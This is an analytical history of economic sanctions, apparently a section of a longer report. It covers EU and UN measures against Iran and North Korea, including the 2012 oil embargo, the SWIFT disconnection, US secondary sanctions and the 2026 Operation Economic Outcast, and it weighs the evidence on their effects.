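The Council's North Korea committee still maintains its list. In November 2026 it amended one entry, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But it has no investigators, and China or Russia can block any name that the eleven governments propose. New findings are therefore more likely to lead to autonomous sanctions. In late October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union cited the team's work and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement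 backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The reports may have helped to justify those sanctions in public, but it is less clear that they caused them, since the United States and Australia help supply the team's information and could have acted on it anyway.

There is little sign so far that the reports have reduced North Korea's income. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, but the team estimates that about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. North Korea's banned coal exports have also rebounded without UN oversight, according to a study by a Seoul human rights group and the British research group Data Desk, described in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The coal's shipping network runs through China and Russia. Both had become less willing to enforce the sanctions well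 before the panel closed, so the loss of UN monitoring may explain only part of the rebound.

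## European Union sanctions on Iran, 2010 to 2012

Western governments had spent years trying to stop Iran from buying nuclear equipment. Between 2010 and 2012 the European Union also targeted the income that paid for it. It banned European companies from investing in Iran's oil and gas industry, buying its oil, or insuring tankers carrying it to other buyers. It also cut about 30 Iranian banks off from the main network for payment messages. No Security Council resolution required these steps. EU governments wanted to make Iran negotiate limits on its nuclear programme, and Iran accepted some limits in November 2013.

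### A decision, then a regulation

Most EU economic sanctions require two legal acts. Ministers from the member states, meeting as the Council of the European Union, first adopt a decision, which commits governments to a policy but does not directly bind companies such as refineries or insurers. The decision must be unanimous, so any of the 27 governments can veto it. For trade and finance, the ministers then adopt a regulation by qualified majority, on a joint proposal from the EU's foreign policy chief and the European Commission. The regulation binds every company in the EU without any national law, but national authorities issue licences and punish violations.

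Ministers can agree sanctions months before a regulation turns them into rules for companies. They agreed further sanctions on Iran on 15 October 2012, but *Council Regulation (EU) No 1263/2012* dates from 21 December.

### Beyond Resolution 1929

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1929, its fourth round of sanctions on Iran, on 9 June 2010. China and Russia voted for it after keeping energy sanctions out. Its preamble only noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and the funding of its nuclear work. Less than seven weeks later, EU ministers used that connection to justify sanctions on the energy industry itself. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 26 July 2010 concerning restrictive measures against Iran* (2010) also went further than the resolution on other subjects:

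| Subject | Resolution 1929 | EU decision of July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Bans items on lists set by the Security Council and its committee | Adds most other dual-use goods on the EU's own control list |
| Asset freezes | Adds Revolutionary Guards and shipping-line names | Adds further names, chosen by the EU under the same criteria |
| Insurance | Calls on states to prevent services that could help nuclear or missile work | Bans insurance for the Iranian government and Iranian companies generally |
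| Air cargo | Calls on states to inspect suspect cargo | Closes EU airports to Iranian cargo flights |
| Oil and gas | Notes the possible link to nuclear funding | Bans key equipment, loans, new stakes and joint ventures |

The energy measures covered exploration, production, refining and liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. European firms could still fulfill contracts they had signed before the decision.

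These measures probably did the most damage to Iran's plans to export liquefied gas. Iran has the world's second-largest gas reserves and was building an export plant on the Gulf coast. The German engineering company Linde, which was to supply the liquefaction technology, pulled out, and the plant was still unfinished more than a decade later. Chinese companies took over some oil and gas projects that Europeans had left, but Iran cancelled one of the largest contracts in 2014 because the Chinese company was working too slowly. Denying Iran this technology reduced what it could earn in future years but did not take money away from the nuclear programme in 2010.

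### The oil embargo

In November 2011 the IAEA published evidence that Iran had worked on the design of a nuclear weapon. EU leaders asked for more sanctions on 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2012/267* (2012), and ministers agreed to an oil embargo on 23 January 2012. PBS's *2012 Iranian Oil Survey* (2012) describes a struggle between foreign ministers who wanted to punish Iran and economic ministers who feared for the oil market. Greece had the most to lose because it was in a debt crisis and Iran was selling it oil on credit when other suppliers wanted cash.

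*Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* banned importing, buying or transporting Iranian crude, and financing or insuring any of these. As a compromise, buyers with contracts from before 23 January 2012 could keep using them until 1 July. A separate exception let European companies accept oil as repayment of Iranian debts, which suited the Italian company Eni. The regulation also banned trade in gold and diamonds with the Iranian government, which could otherwise have taken gold as payment for its oil.

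Estimates of how much oil the embargo affected vary. PBS puts EU purchases in 2011 at 450,000 barrels a day, about 20% of Iran's exports. Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports* (2012) puts them at 550,000 to 600,000, about a quarter. By either estimate, most of Iran's oil exports went elsewhere, mainly to China, India, Japan and South Korea, and the EU could not forbid refineries there from buying them.

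### Insuring a tanker to South Korea

The EU could, however, forbid European insurers to cover the voyage. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), European insurers covered about 95% of the world's tankers. Most of this insurance comes from protection and indemnity clubs, associations in which shipowners insure one another against oil spills and other claims.

If a South Korean refinery chartered a Greek-owned tanker to bring two million barrels from Iran, the cargo would be worth $200 million at $100 a barrel, but a bad spill could cost a billion dollars or more to clean up. Ports therefore turn away tankers without proof of insurance. Once the owner's insurance club withdrew its cover, the tanker could not unload in South Korea, even though buying the oil would break no Korean law. The London insurance market was a chokepoint, a point in a network that most traffic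 must pass through and that one state or a few can close. The ban was not a secondary sanction, because the EU was regulating its own insurers and threatened no one in South Korea.

Asian governments found ways around the EU ban on insuring tankers that carried Iranian oil. Japan's parliament passed a law in June 2012 under which the state would cover up to $7.6 billion in claims for each tanker. South Korea stopped importing Iranian oil in July and resumed in the autumn, using Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance. China and India also used Iran's fleet, and Indian state insurers offered limited cover for Indian ships.

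Monthly exports followed the same course. *2012 Iranian Oil Survey* (Reed, 2012) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 930,000 barrels a day for July 2012, compared with an average of 2.2 million in 2011. Exports then partly recovered, averaging 1.5 million for all of 2012, according to Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions the Year in Review*. The recovery suggests that the insurance ban reduced exports most in its first months, before buyers had arranged other cover. But the EU embargo and new American penalties on foreign banks took effect at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of July's fall the insurance ban caused.

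### The central bank and SWIFT

The January package also froze the assets of Iran's central bank in the EU, with exceptions for authorised trade. The bank collected much of the country's oil income in foreign currency and sold some of it to support the rial, which it could not do with frozen funds. Regulation 267/2012 required European banks to notify the authorities in advance of transfers above €10,000 to or from Iranians, even for food or medicine, and most transfers of €40,000 or more needed permission. The October 2012 package barred European financial firms from most dealings with Iranian banks unless the authorities approved. The Isle of Man, a British dependency with a large finance industry, then revoked one of its own orders because the EU rule did nearly the same thing, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions Iran*.

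SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries payment instructions between banks but does not hold or move money. If an Iranian bank wants its correspondent bank in Istanbul to pay a Turkish supplier, it sends a message in a standard format giving the amount, the account and the names. The Turkish bank's computers can read the message and check that it is genuine, and the bank then pays the supplier from the Iranian bank's account. In 2012 more than 10,000 institutions in 210 countries used the network. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) finds that SWIFT carries the vast majority of the messages needed for international payments and that there are very few alternatives.

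SWIFT had always tried to stay neutral. Cipriani and colleagues describe how human rights groups asked it from 2004 to disconnect banks belonging to Myanmar's military rulers, and how it refused because no EU law required it to. Early in 2012, members of the US Congress prepared sanctions against SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian banks. The EU then created a legal requirement through the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012), adopted on 15 March, which added a paragraph to the 2010 decision banning "specialised financial messaging services" for listed banks. SWIFT disconnected those banks two days later, which its chief executive called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step", according to SWIFT (2012). DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that about 30 banks were disconnected. Iranian banks that the EU had not listed stayed connected.

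Disconnecting the listed Iranian banks from SWIFT changed little inside the EU, because their accounts there were already frozen. It had more effect on their business with banks in countries such as Turkey, India and China, where EU asset freezes did not apply. Those banks could still accept instructions by telephone, fax or courier, but this was slow and open to fraud, and many were unwilling to do it.

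The main evidence that cutting Iran off from SWIFT hurt the country comes from officials who supported the measure. FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that campaigned for such measures, quotes Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, who called the combined effect of the SWIFT and oil sanctions "very, very significant". Geithner did not try to separate the two effects, and nobody seems to have produced a convincing estimate of the effect of the SWIFT sanctions alone.

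The financial measures also stopped trade that the sanctions allowed. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* reports that shortages of food and medicine became more common because exporters could not find a bank to handle payment. Trade also moved to intermediaries in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, where outsiders could see less of it.

### Less oil money, more centrifuges

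Oil brought in about 80% of Iran's export earnings, so the fall in sales hurt the whole economy. Exports of crude and similar light oils fell by 39% in 2012, to their lowest level since 1986, and oil production fell by 17%, according to USIP's *Part I*. But the nuclear programme grew, and the table lists the economic figures alongside those from the IAEA's inspection reports.

| | Before | After |
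|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | 2.6 million (2011) | 1.4 million (2014) |
| Oil export revenue | $95 billion (2011) | $69 billion (2012) |
| Rials to the dollar, free market | about 12,000 (mid-2011) | about 35,000 (October 2012) |
| Official inflation | 12% (year to March 2011) | 31% (year to March 2013) |
| Change in output | up about 3% (year to March 2012) | down about 7% (year to March 2013) |
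| Installed centrifuges | about 9,000 (August 2010) | about 19,000 (November 2013) |
| Uranium gas enriched up to 5%, total produced | 2,800 kg (August 2010) | 10,400 kg (November 2013) |
| Uranium gas enriched up to 20%, total produced | 22 kg (August 2010) | 410 kg (November 2013) |

The revenue figures come from the EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013), and the export figures come from its *Iranian Crude Exports Plummet Following Sanctions* (2015). The 2015 report attributes about half of the fall in exports to EU countries and about half to Asia. The EU's half of the 1.2 million barrel fall, about 600,000 barrels, was roughly everything it had been buying. Asian buyers, who had to consider American penalties as well as the insurance ban, cut their purchases by different amounts. Rhodium Group found that in 2012 Japan's purchases fell by 40%, South Korea's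 by 36%, China's by 21% and India's by 12%.

Government policy also contributed to the economic crisis. In December 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government cut subsidies on fuel and bread, which raised prices steeply, and it also printed money to pay for a huge housing scheme. Inflation was rising before the oil embargo. However, the rial lost about a third of its value in a few days around the start of October 2012, after months of very low exports, and a collapse on that scale is hard to explain without sanctions.

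The centrifuge figures show no obvious delay. Only about half of the machines installed by late 2013 were enriching uranium, and Iran might have installed more or better machines if it had been richer. But a centrifuge programme costs little compared with an oil industry, and the government could protect the programme's budget while ordinary Iranians paid higher prices. Iran did slow down in one respect, by converting much of its 20% enriched uranium into an oxide for reactor fuel. This kept its stock of enriched gas below the amount that Israel had publicly treated as a reason to attack. The threat of an Israeli attack was probably a stronger reason for this restraint than European sanctions were.

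### Did sanctions produce the 2013 deal?

On 24 November 2013 Iran signed an interim agreement in Geneva with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. Iran agreed that for six months it would stop enriching uranium above 5%, dilute or convert its 20% enriched uranium, and install no more centrifuges. In return it got access to $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money and relief from some sanctions. In January 2014 the EU suspended its ban on insuring tankers that carried Iranian oil to Iran's remaining customers.

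Many of the officials involved credit the sanctions. Richard Nephew, who helped design the American sanctions, argued in *The Art of Sanctions* (2018) that sanctions work when they cause more pain than the target is willing to bear, provided the target can see an acceptable way out. Iran in 2013 fits this description fairly well. Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, won the presidential election that June with just over half the vote, after campaigning against Iran's isolation and telling voters that centrifuges should spin but people's livelihoods should too. He took office in August and reached an agreement less than four months later.

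Trita Parsi, founder of an Iranian-American organisation that favoured diplomacy, gave more weight to an American concession. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop all enrichment, but *Losing an Enemy* (2017) describes secret talks in Oman in March 2013 at which American diplomats indicated that the United States could accept limited enrichment in Iran. The Geneva agreement then provided for a "mutually defined enrichment programme" in any final deal. In Parsi's account, Iran had been willing to accept limits for years. In 2005, when it had fewer than 200 centrifuges, negotiators led by Rouhani offered to cap the programme, but the Europeans insisted on no enrichment. In May 2010, before the toughest sanctions, Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, but the United States rejected the terms.

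The timing of the talks does not establish whether sanctions led Iran to negotiate. The Oman talks began while Ahmadinejad was still president, so Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had approved contact with Washington before voters chose Rouhani. The first meeting was in July 2012, when Iran's oil exports collapsed, but Oman had been trying to arrange one for some time. Formal talks in Kazakhstan in early 2013 failed even though the sanctions were already close to their harshest. At that point the other governments had not publicly accepted Iranian enrichment, and Iran's negotiator was a hardliner, so both sides' positions changed before the agreement in November.

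The 2010 offer is weaker evidence of Iran's willingness to compromise than it looks, because it covered only one batch of uranium and Iran meant to go on enriching to 20%. Iran gave up enriching to 20% in 2013, which suggests that economic pressure had made it more willing to compromise. But the EU and the United States did not get the end to all enrichment that they had been demanding. The sanctions partly succeeded as coercion, and probably only because Washington reduced its demand. By 2013 Iran also had about 19,000 centrifuges to bargain with, around 100 times as many as in 2005.

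### Bank Mellat in court

A company on the EU's list can ask the General Court in Luxembourg, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice, to annul the listing. Many Iranian companies did so, and the judges deferred to the government much less than American judges do on listings under Executive Order 13382. The 2010 decision required ministers to give listed companies their reasons and consider their replies. The courts held that if a company disputed those reasons, ministers also had to produce evidence for them.

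The EU added Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest banks, to its sanctions list in July 2010, calling it state-owned and accusing it of supporting the nuclear and missile programmes. The General Court annulled the listing in January 2013. It found that the Iranian state held only about 20% of the bank's shares, that some of the accusations were too vague to answer, and that the EU had not proved the rest. Bank Saderat won a similar judgment a week later, and more banks and Iran's national shipping line won theirs that September. The EU also said that Fulmen, an electrical company, had installed equipment at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, but it produced no evidence because the information came from confidential sources. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2013 that confidentiality did not excuse the lack of evidence.

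When a court annulled a firm's listing, ministers often listed the firm again on new grounds. Since January 2012 the EU had been able to list anyone who gave financial or logistical support to the Iranian government, which was much easier to prove than help with the nuclear programme. It relisted the shipping line in November 2013 and the national tanker company in 2015, and the courts upheld both relistings. The Court of Justice also restored the original listing of Kala Naft, which bought equipment for Iran's state oil company, because such equipment could be used in the nuclear programme.

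Court challenges also took so long that winning might not help. An annulment did not take effect while the EU's appeal was pending, so Bank Mellat stayed on the list after it won. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in February 2016, a month after the EU had delisted the bank under the nuclear deal. The rulings exposed a weakness in the EU's reliance on intelligence that governments would not show to judges. The General Court has since adopted a procedure for considering secret evidence.

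### The sanctions restored in 2025

The EU lifted its main economic sanctions in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, but ministers had promised to restore them if Iran seriously broke its commitments. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1975 of 29 September 2025* (Council of the EU, 2025) records that the EU's foreign policy chief, France and Germany recommended on 29 August 2025 that the sanctions return as soon as the UN ones did. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had begun snapback the day before. Two days after the UN sanctions returned, ministers adopted both the decision and the regulation, without the two-month gap between them in 2012. They had the old texts ready to amend. The sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before 30 September 2025 that respected the nuclear deal. Ten other European countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, aligned with the new listings,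 according to the Council of the EU (2025).

The oil embargo, the central bank freeze and the bans on energy equipment are back in force, as the Council of the EU's *EU sanctions against Iran* shows. They are unlikely to repeat the shock of 2012, because European refineries have bought almost no Iranian oil since American sanctions returned in 2018. Most of the oil now goes to China, often in old tankers without European insurance.

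The EU has since added measures with other purposes. In January 2026 it widened its ban on exporting drone and missile components, according to the Council of the EU. In February it put the Revolutionary Guards on its terrorist list (Council of the EU, *EU Terrorist List*, 2026). In May it extended another set of sanctions to people who threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The EU's bans now also cover shipping, oil and gas goods and basic industrial items, according to Bernatskyi's *Europe Aligned with Iran Sanctions Long Before D-Day* (2026). Some of this widening restores rules from 2010 and 2012.

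Because the EU had so many grounds for sanctions, a nuclear agreement would no longer end them all. When the United States and Iran reached a deal in June 2026, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that it did not automatically lift the European sanctions, according to ABC Color's *Kallas reitera que el acuerdo con Irán no supone el fin de...* (2026). In November she announced that the EU was preparing more sanctions, this time over cyberattacks that France blames on Iran and that targeted refrigerated counters in French supermarkets, as B.T.'s *EU forbereder sanktioner mod Iran efter cyberangreb i Frankrig* (2026) reported.

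## United States secondary sanctions on Iran since 2018

In 2012 the United States and the European Union jointly pressured Iran. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The EU wanted to keep the deal and tried to protect its companies from the sanctions that followed. Washington therefore had to cut Iran's income without the support of European laws and against European wishes, which it did mainly through secondary sanctions.

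### The Iranian market or the American one

Executive Order 13902, which Trump signed in January 2020, authorizes two kinds of sanctions, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*. The Treasury can freeze the American property of anyone who operates in a named sector of Iran's economy, or who does significant business with those who do. It can also cut off a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in New York if the bank knowingly handles significant transactions with such a sector. Officials weigh a transaction's size, frequency and purpose to decide whether it is significant. There is no fixed threshold, so a bank cannot calculate how much Iranian business is safe.

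A large South Korean refiner that buys 100,000 barrels of Iranian crude a day, at $5 a barrel less than the alternatives, saves about $180 million a year. It may also buy its other crude in dollars, borrow billions from international banks and sell jet fuel in California. If the Treasury designates it, its lenders will refuse to renew its loans and its Californian customers will have to stop buying. If that business is worth $10 billion, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $500 million. The refiner therefore turns down the Iranian oil, and its bank would probably have refused the payment anyway.

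Small independent refineries in China's Shandong province, which traders call "teapots", became Iran's main customers. They have much less to lose from US sanctions because they can buy crude in yuan, borrow from local banks and sell their petrol inside China. The discount on Iranian crude may be their entire profit.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how one government can force such a choice on companies worldwide. They looked at the shape of trade and financial networks. People joining a payment system prefer the one that most others already use, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Companies built these hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states. Many earlier writers had expected trade and finance to restrain governments, because each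 side would depend on the other.

A state with power over a financial network can use it to watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the US Treasury obtained payment records from SWIFT to trace terrorists' money. A state can also shut others out of the network, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". The EU did this in 2012, when it made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

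A state can cut other countries off from a network if the network has few hubs and no easy way around them, the state has legal authority over a hub, and it has agencies and laws that let it use that authority. The United States meets these conditions in dollar banking. It also has authority over many of the companies at the centre of the internet, but Farrell and Newman found that it used them mostly for surveillance because it had few legal means of cutting other countries off.

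Critics answer that closing a chokepoint gives others a reason to build a way around it. Jacob Lew, then US treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the dollar. Russia had started its own financial messaging system in 2014, and China launched a payment network for the yuan in 2015. In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), Daniel McDowell found that governments facing American sanctions often held fewer dollars and bought gold. Farrell and Newman had expected such attempts, so the disagreement is largely about how fast the attempts will succeed. Progress has been slow so far. The dollar's share of the world's currency reserves fell from about 70% in 2000 to under 60% by 2025, but only a minority of the shift went into yuan.

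A sanctioned country may not need a replacement for the whole dollar system, because a few banks with no American business to lose can handle a great deal of oil money. The Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system in 2012 for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun then had no American business left to protect, and it remained a main channel for Chinese trade with Iran.

The theory also explains who can shut others out better than it explains whether the excluded state will change its policy.

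### The blocking statute and INSTEX

The EU's first defence was its blocking statute, a 1996 law written against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to obey listed American laws, lets them sue for losses those laws cause, and stops EU courts from enforcing American judgments based on them. The European Commission added the revived Iran sanctions to the list in August 2018. A company can ask for permission to obey the sanctions if refusing would seriously harm it.

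European companies left Iran under the threat of US sanctions. The French oil company Total had agreed to develop part of South Pars, Iran's giant offshore gas field. In May 2018 it announced it would withdraw unless the United States gave it a sanctions waiver. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, and Americans owned over 30% of its shares. Total had more than $10 billion invested in the United States but had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian contract. EU trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

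The EU blocking statute was hard to enforce because a company could stop doing business with Iran for commercial reasons, or claim that it had. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, in Germany. The contracts were worth about €2,000 a month, while Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that a company could end such a contract without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggested it was obeying American sanctions, it had to prove otherwise. Even a company that lost such a case risked less than it would have by defying the sanctions, since the maximum German fine was €500,000.

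France, Germany and the United Kingdom also tried to build a payment channel that avoided American banks. In January 2019 they founded a company in Paris called the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX). It would match trades. If a German firm sold €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital and an Italian firm bought €1 million of Iranian pistachios, the Italian firm would pay the German one. In Iran, a partner company would arrange for the hospital to pay the pistachio grower in rials. No money would move between Europe and Iran, so no correspondent bank could block the payments.

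INSTEX required roughly equal trade in both directions, and oil was the only product Iran could have sold to Europe in large quantities. The three governments at first limited INSTEX to goods such as food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted. It completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in 2023. They said that Iran had blocked further deals, while Iranian officials complained that Europe had offered too little. INSTEX is evidence against the idea that sanctions quickly produce alternatives, because European companies were afraid to use it even though their own rich governments, with advanced banks, had built it.

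### Selling oil to China

Iran was exporting about 2.5 million barrels of crude a day before Trump left the nuclear deal. The United States reimposed oil sanctions in November 2018 but gave six-month waivers to eight buyers, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. After the waivers ended in May 2019, nearly all of Iran's customers except China stopped buying, and by 2020 most estimates of its exports were below 500,000 barrels a day. This was a deeper cut than the United States and the EU together had achieved between 2012 and 2014.

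Exports then recovered through a trade designed to avoid American penalties. An old tanker loads at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, switches off its transponder or broadcasts a false position, and meets another tanker off Malaysia. The second tanker takes the oil to Shandong with papers describing it as Malaysian, and the refinery that buys it pays a front company in yuan. Iran International, citing the tanker-tracking firm Kpler, reported that Iran delivered an average of 1.38 million barrels a day to China in 2025. That was only 7% less than in 2024, although Trump had revived his "maximum pressure" policy in February 2025. China was by then effectively the only buyer of Iranian crude, which helped the teapots demand discounts.

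High export figures can also include oil that buyers have not yet received. FDD's *Iran’s Oil Exports Remained Near Peak in November* (2025) put exports of crude and oil products at 2.06 million barrels a day and took this as a sign that sanctions were failing. But Middle East Forum's *Iran Increases Floating Oil Storage Amid Difficulty in Deliveries to China* reported that over two months that autumn, Iran loaded 1.95 million barrels a day and delivered fewer than 1.2 million to China. Much of the rest sat in tankers near Chinese waters. The Treasury had begun sanctioning small independent Chinese refineries in March 2025, which may have made other refineries more cautious.

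Sanctioning large Chinese companies is riskier for Washington. In September 2019 the Treasury imposed sanctions on two subsidiaries of COSCO, China's state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. Oil traders around the world avoided COSCO's tankers, and freight rates jumped. Four months later the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the subsidiary that ran many of the tankers.

### Enrichment up to 60%

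The loss of oil income did not make Iran accept American terms. In May 2018 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, presented twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and withdrawal from Syria. Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's main limits for about a year while the Europeans tried to preserve its trade. In May 2019, days after the oil waivers ended, President Hassan Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore oil sales and banking. In July Iran exceeded the deal's enrichment limit of 3.67%. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

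Defenders of maximum pressure point out that Iran began enriching uranium to 60% under President Joe Biden, who wanted to return to the deal, and that oil sales recovered during his term. They argue that the pressure would have worked if Washington had kept it up. The first breaches are harder to explain this way, because Iran made them when its exports were collapsing and linked them directly to the lost trade. The later breaches also had other causes. The move to 20% followed the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and the move to 60% came days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for the killing and the explosion.

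Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2013 but made no similar concession in 2020, even though it was selling less oil by then. This was probably because the United States offered worse terms. In 2013 it was ready to accept some enrichment, and European governments could lift their own sanctions as part of a deal. After 2018 the United States demanded much more, and Iran had just seen an American president cancel the sanctions relief his predecessor had promised. Without Europe, the United States could still reduce Iran's income, but it had less to offer in return for concessions.

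### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A preliminary deal in June soon collapsed. According to the Polish editor Tomasz Kasprowicz, by late August Iran had suspended official talks and indicated that it would wait for the next American president. On 24 August Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, launched Operation Economic Outcast. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it was meant to make Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and reach a lasting peace agreement.

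The U.S. Treasury's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026) added five sectors to those the order covers: aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology. A Turkish firm that repairs an Iranian airline's jets now risks designation even if the airline is not on any sanctions list. The Treasury and State Department also designated nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and the Treasury suspended five licences, including those for family remittances, academic exchanges and sport. Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) observes that none of the five licences gave Iran's government meaningful support, so the suspension mainly affects ordinary Iranians.

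Another measure concerned the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran was demanding payments or information from ships in return for safe passage. The Treasury warned that foreign shipowners could face sanctions for dealing with the three Iranian bodies involved, even if they only answered questions. Shipowners who refused to cooperate, however, could risk an Iranian attack.

Davis Polk considers the package less dramatic than the speeches about it, since the Treasury already had most of the powers it needed. Much of the campaign consisted of threats. Bessent said that every country had a "defined timeline" for ending the activities Washington had identified. He also warned of new secondary sanctions every week, at first mainly on banks, according to i24NEWS's *EU joins US-led "Operation Economic Outcast" against Iran* (2026).

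The first bank was Banque Misr, a large Egyptian state bank. On 28 August FinCEN proposed to forbid correspondent accounts for the bank's five branches in the United Arab Emirates, under the same law it had used against Banco Delta Asia. FinCEN alleged that 103 Iranian front companies had moved $1.8 billion through the branches (Pape, *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*, 2026). As in Macau, the proposal had effects before it became a rule. Within two days the UAE's central bank ordered an urgent investigation, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank orders urgent probe into Banque Misr branches* (2026). Africa Intelligence's *Banque Misr races to avert US blacklisting over Iran-linked transactions* (2026) reports that the bank recruited financiers, diplomats and Gulf allies to argue its case.

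In October the Treasury designated an Iraqi bank that it accused of supplying Iran with dollars. Newsroom America's *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank* (2026) reports that the State Department designated a Cuban bank the same day. The Treasury said the Cuban bank had served a sanctioned Iranian bank since at least 2022.

On 23 November the Treasury sanctioned some of the exchange houses that handle much of Iran's foreign trade. An importer in Tehran who owes a Chinese supplier $500,000 can give an exchange house the equivalent in rials. The exchange house then tells a Hong Kong front company holding money from an oil sale to pay the supplier. The dollars never enter Iran, and the bank in Hong Kong sees only a local trading company paying a manufacturer. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front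 Companies* (2026) describes a system under Iran's central bank that uses thousands of front companies, mostly in Dubai and Hong Kong. The Treasury designated just over two dozen exchange houses, companies and people, so the sanctions did not cover most of the system.

Secrecy also costs Iran money. The Treasury says that the people running these networks increasingly keep the export earnings for themselves. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Iran cannot easily sue a front company that exists to hide its connection with Iran.

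### Europe's endorsement

On 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers, the EU welcomed "additional economic pressure" on Iran, including the American operation, in a statement. It also said it was ready to take further measures, according to Xinhua's *Iran condemns EU support for U.S. economic operation against Iran* (2026). Bessent announced that the EU had formally joined the operation, but Euronews' *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (2026) pointed out that the statement fell well short of that. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Europe was "merely executing Washington's orders" and could no longer speak of strategic autonomy.

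Bernatskyi argues that the EU would have lost little by announcing a similar campaign, because it had already widened its own sanctions after September 2025. Yet the August package also designated several Greek companies for supporting Iranian oil shipments. The EU had used a law to resist such penalties in 2018, but in 2026 it welcomed a campaign that imposed them on European firms. Bernatskyi also warns that aid organisations working in Iran face more risk.

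### Sanctions, war and blockade

Iran's crude exports fell to nothing in 2026, which sanctions alone had never achieved. The monthly figures follow the American naval blockade more closely than they follow the sanctions:

| Period in 2026 | Oil exports, barrels a day | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.84 million | War, but no blockade |
| May | about 260,000 | Blockade since 13 April |
| July | almost 1 million, mostly in the first half of the month | Blockade lifted in mid-June, resumed on 14 July |
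| Late August to mid-October | none | Blockade, with Economic Outcast from 24 August |

The March and May figures are from Kpler data, reported by RTÉ and The Nation Thailand respectively. The others come from Bloomberg's *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026), which used satellite images and ship-tracking data. Bloomberg also cites United Against Nuclear Iran, an advocacy group that tracks tankers. The group found that no tanker carrying Iranian crude had left the area since mid-July, more than five weeks before Economic Outcast began, so the new sanctions cannot have caused the stoppage.

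The earlier fall had causes besides the blockade. Claire Jungman, an analyst at the tracking firm Vortexa, also cited the disruption around Hormuz and the reluctance of shipowners and insurers to send ships into a war. Energy Connects' *Iran’s Oil Lifeline Faces ‘Biggest Test Yet’ as China Steps Back* (2026) reports that China's independent "teapot" refineries were losing money and buying less, and that recent American sanctions had made some of them wary. The Treasury had also issued and then revoked a licence easing some restrictions on Iranian oil, so the sanctions were changing during the same months as the fighting. Once no crude could leave, nobody could observe whether the August measures would have led Chinese refineries to refuse it.

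The smaller cargoes that did get out show more clearly what sanctions do by themselves. Dalatey and Saul (2026), in *Exclusive-Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows*, describe at least eight tankers, six of them already under American sanctions, that carried Iranian cooking gas past the blockade after mid-July. Iran had recently begun hiding such cargoes among other Gulf producers' ship-to-ship transfers off Oman. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea* reports that another gas tanker, the Hong Gui, delivered an Iranian cargo to Pakistan in September, but turned back on another voyage when an American military helicopter ordered it to.

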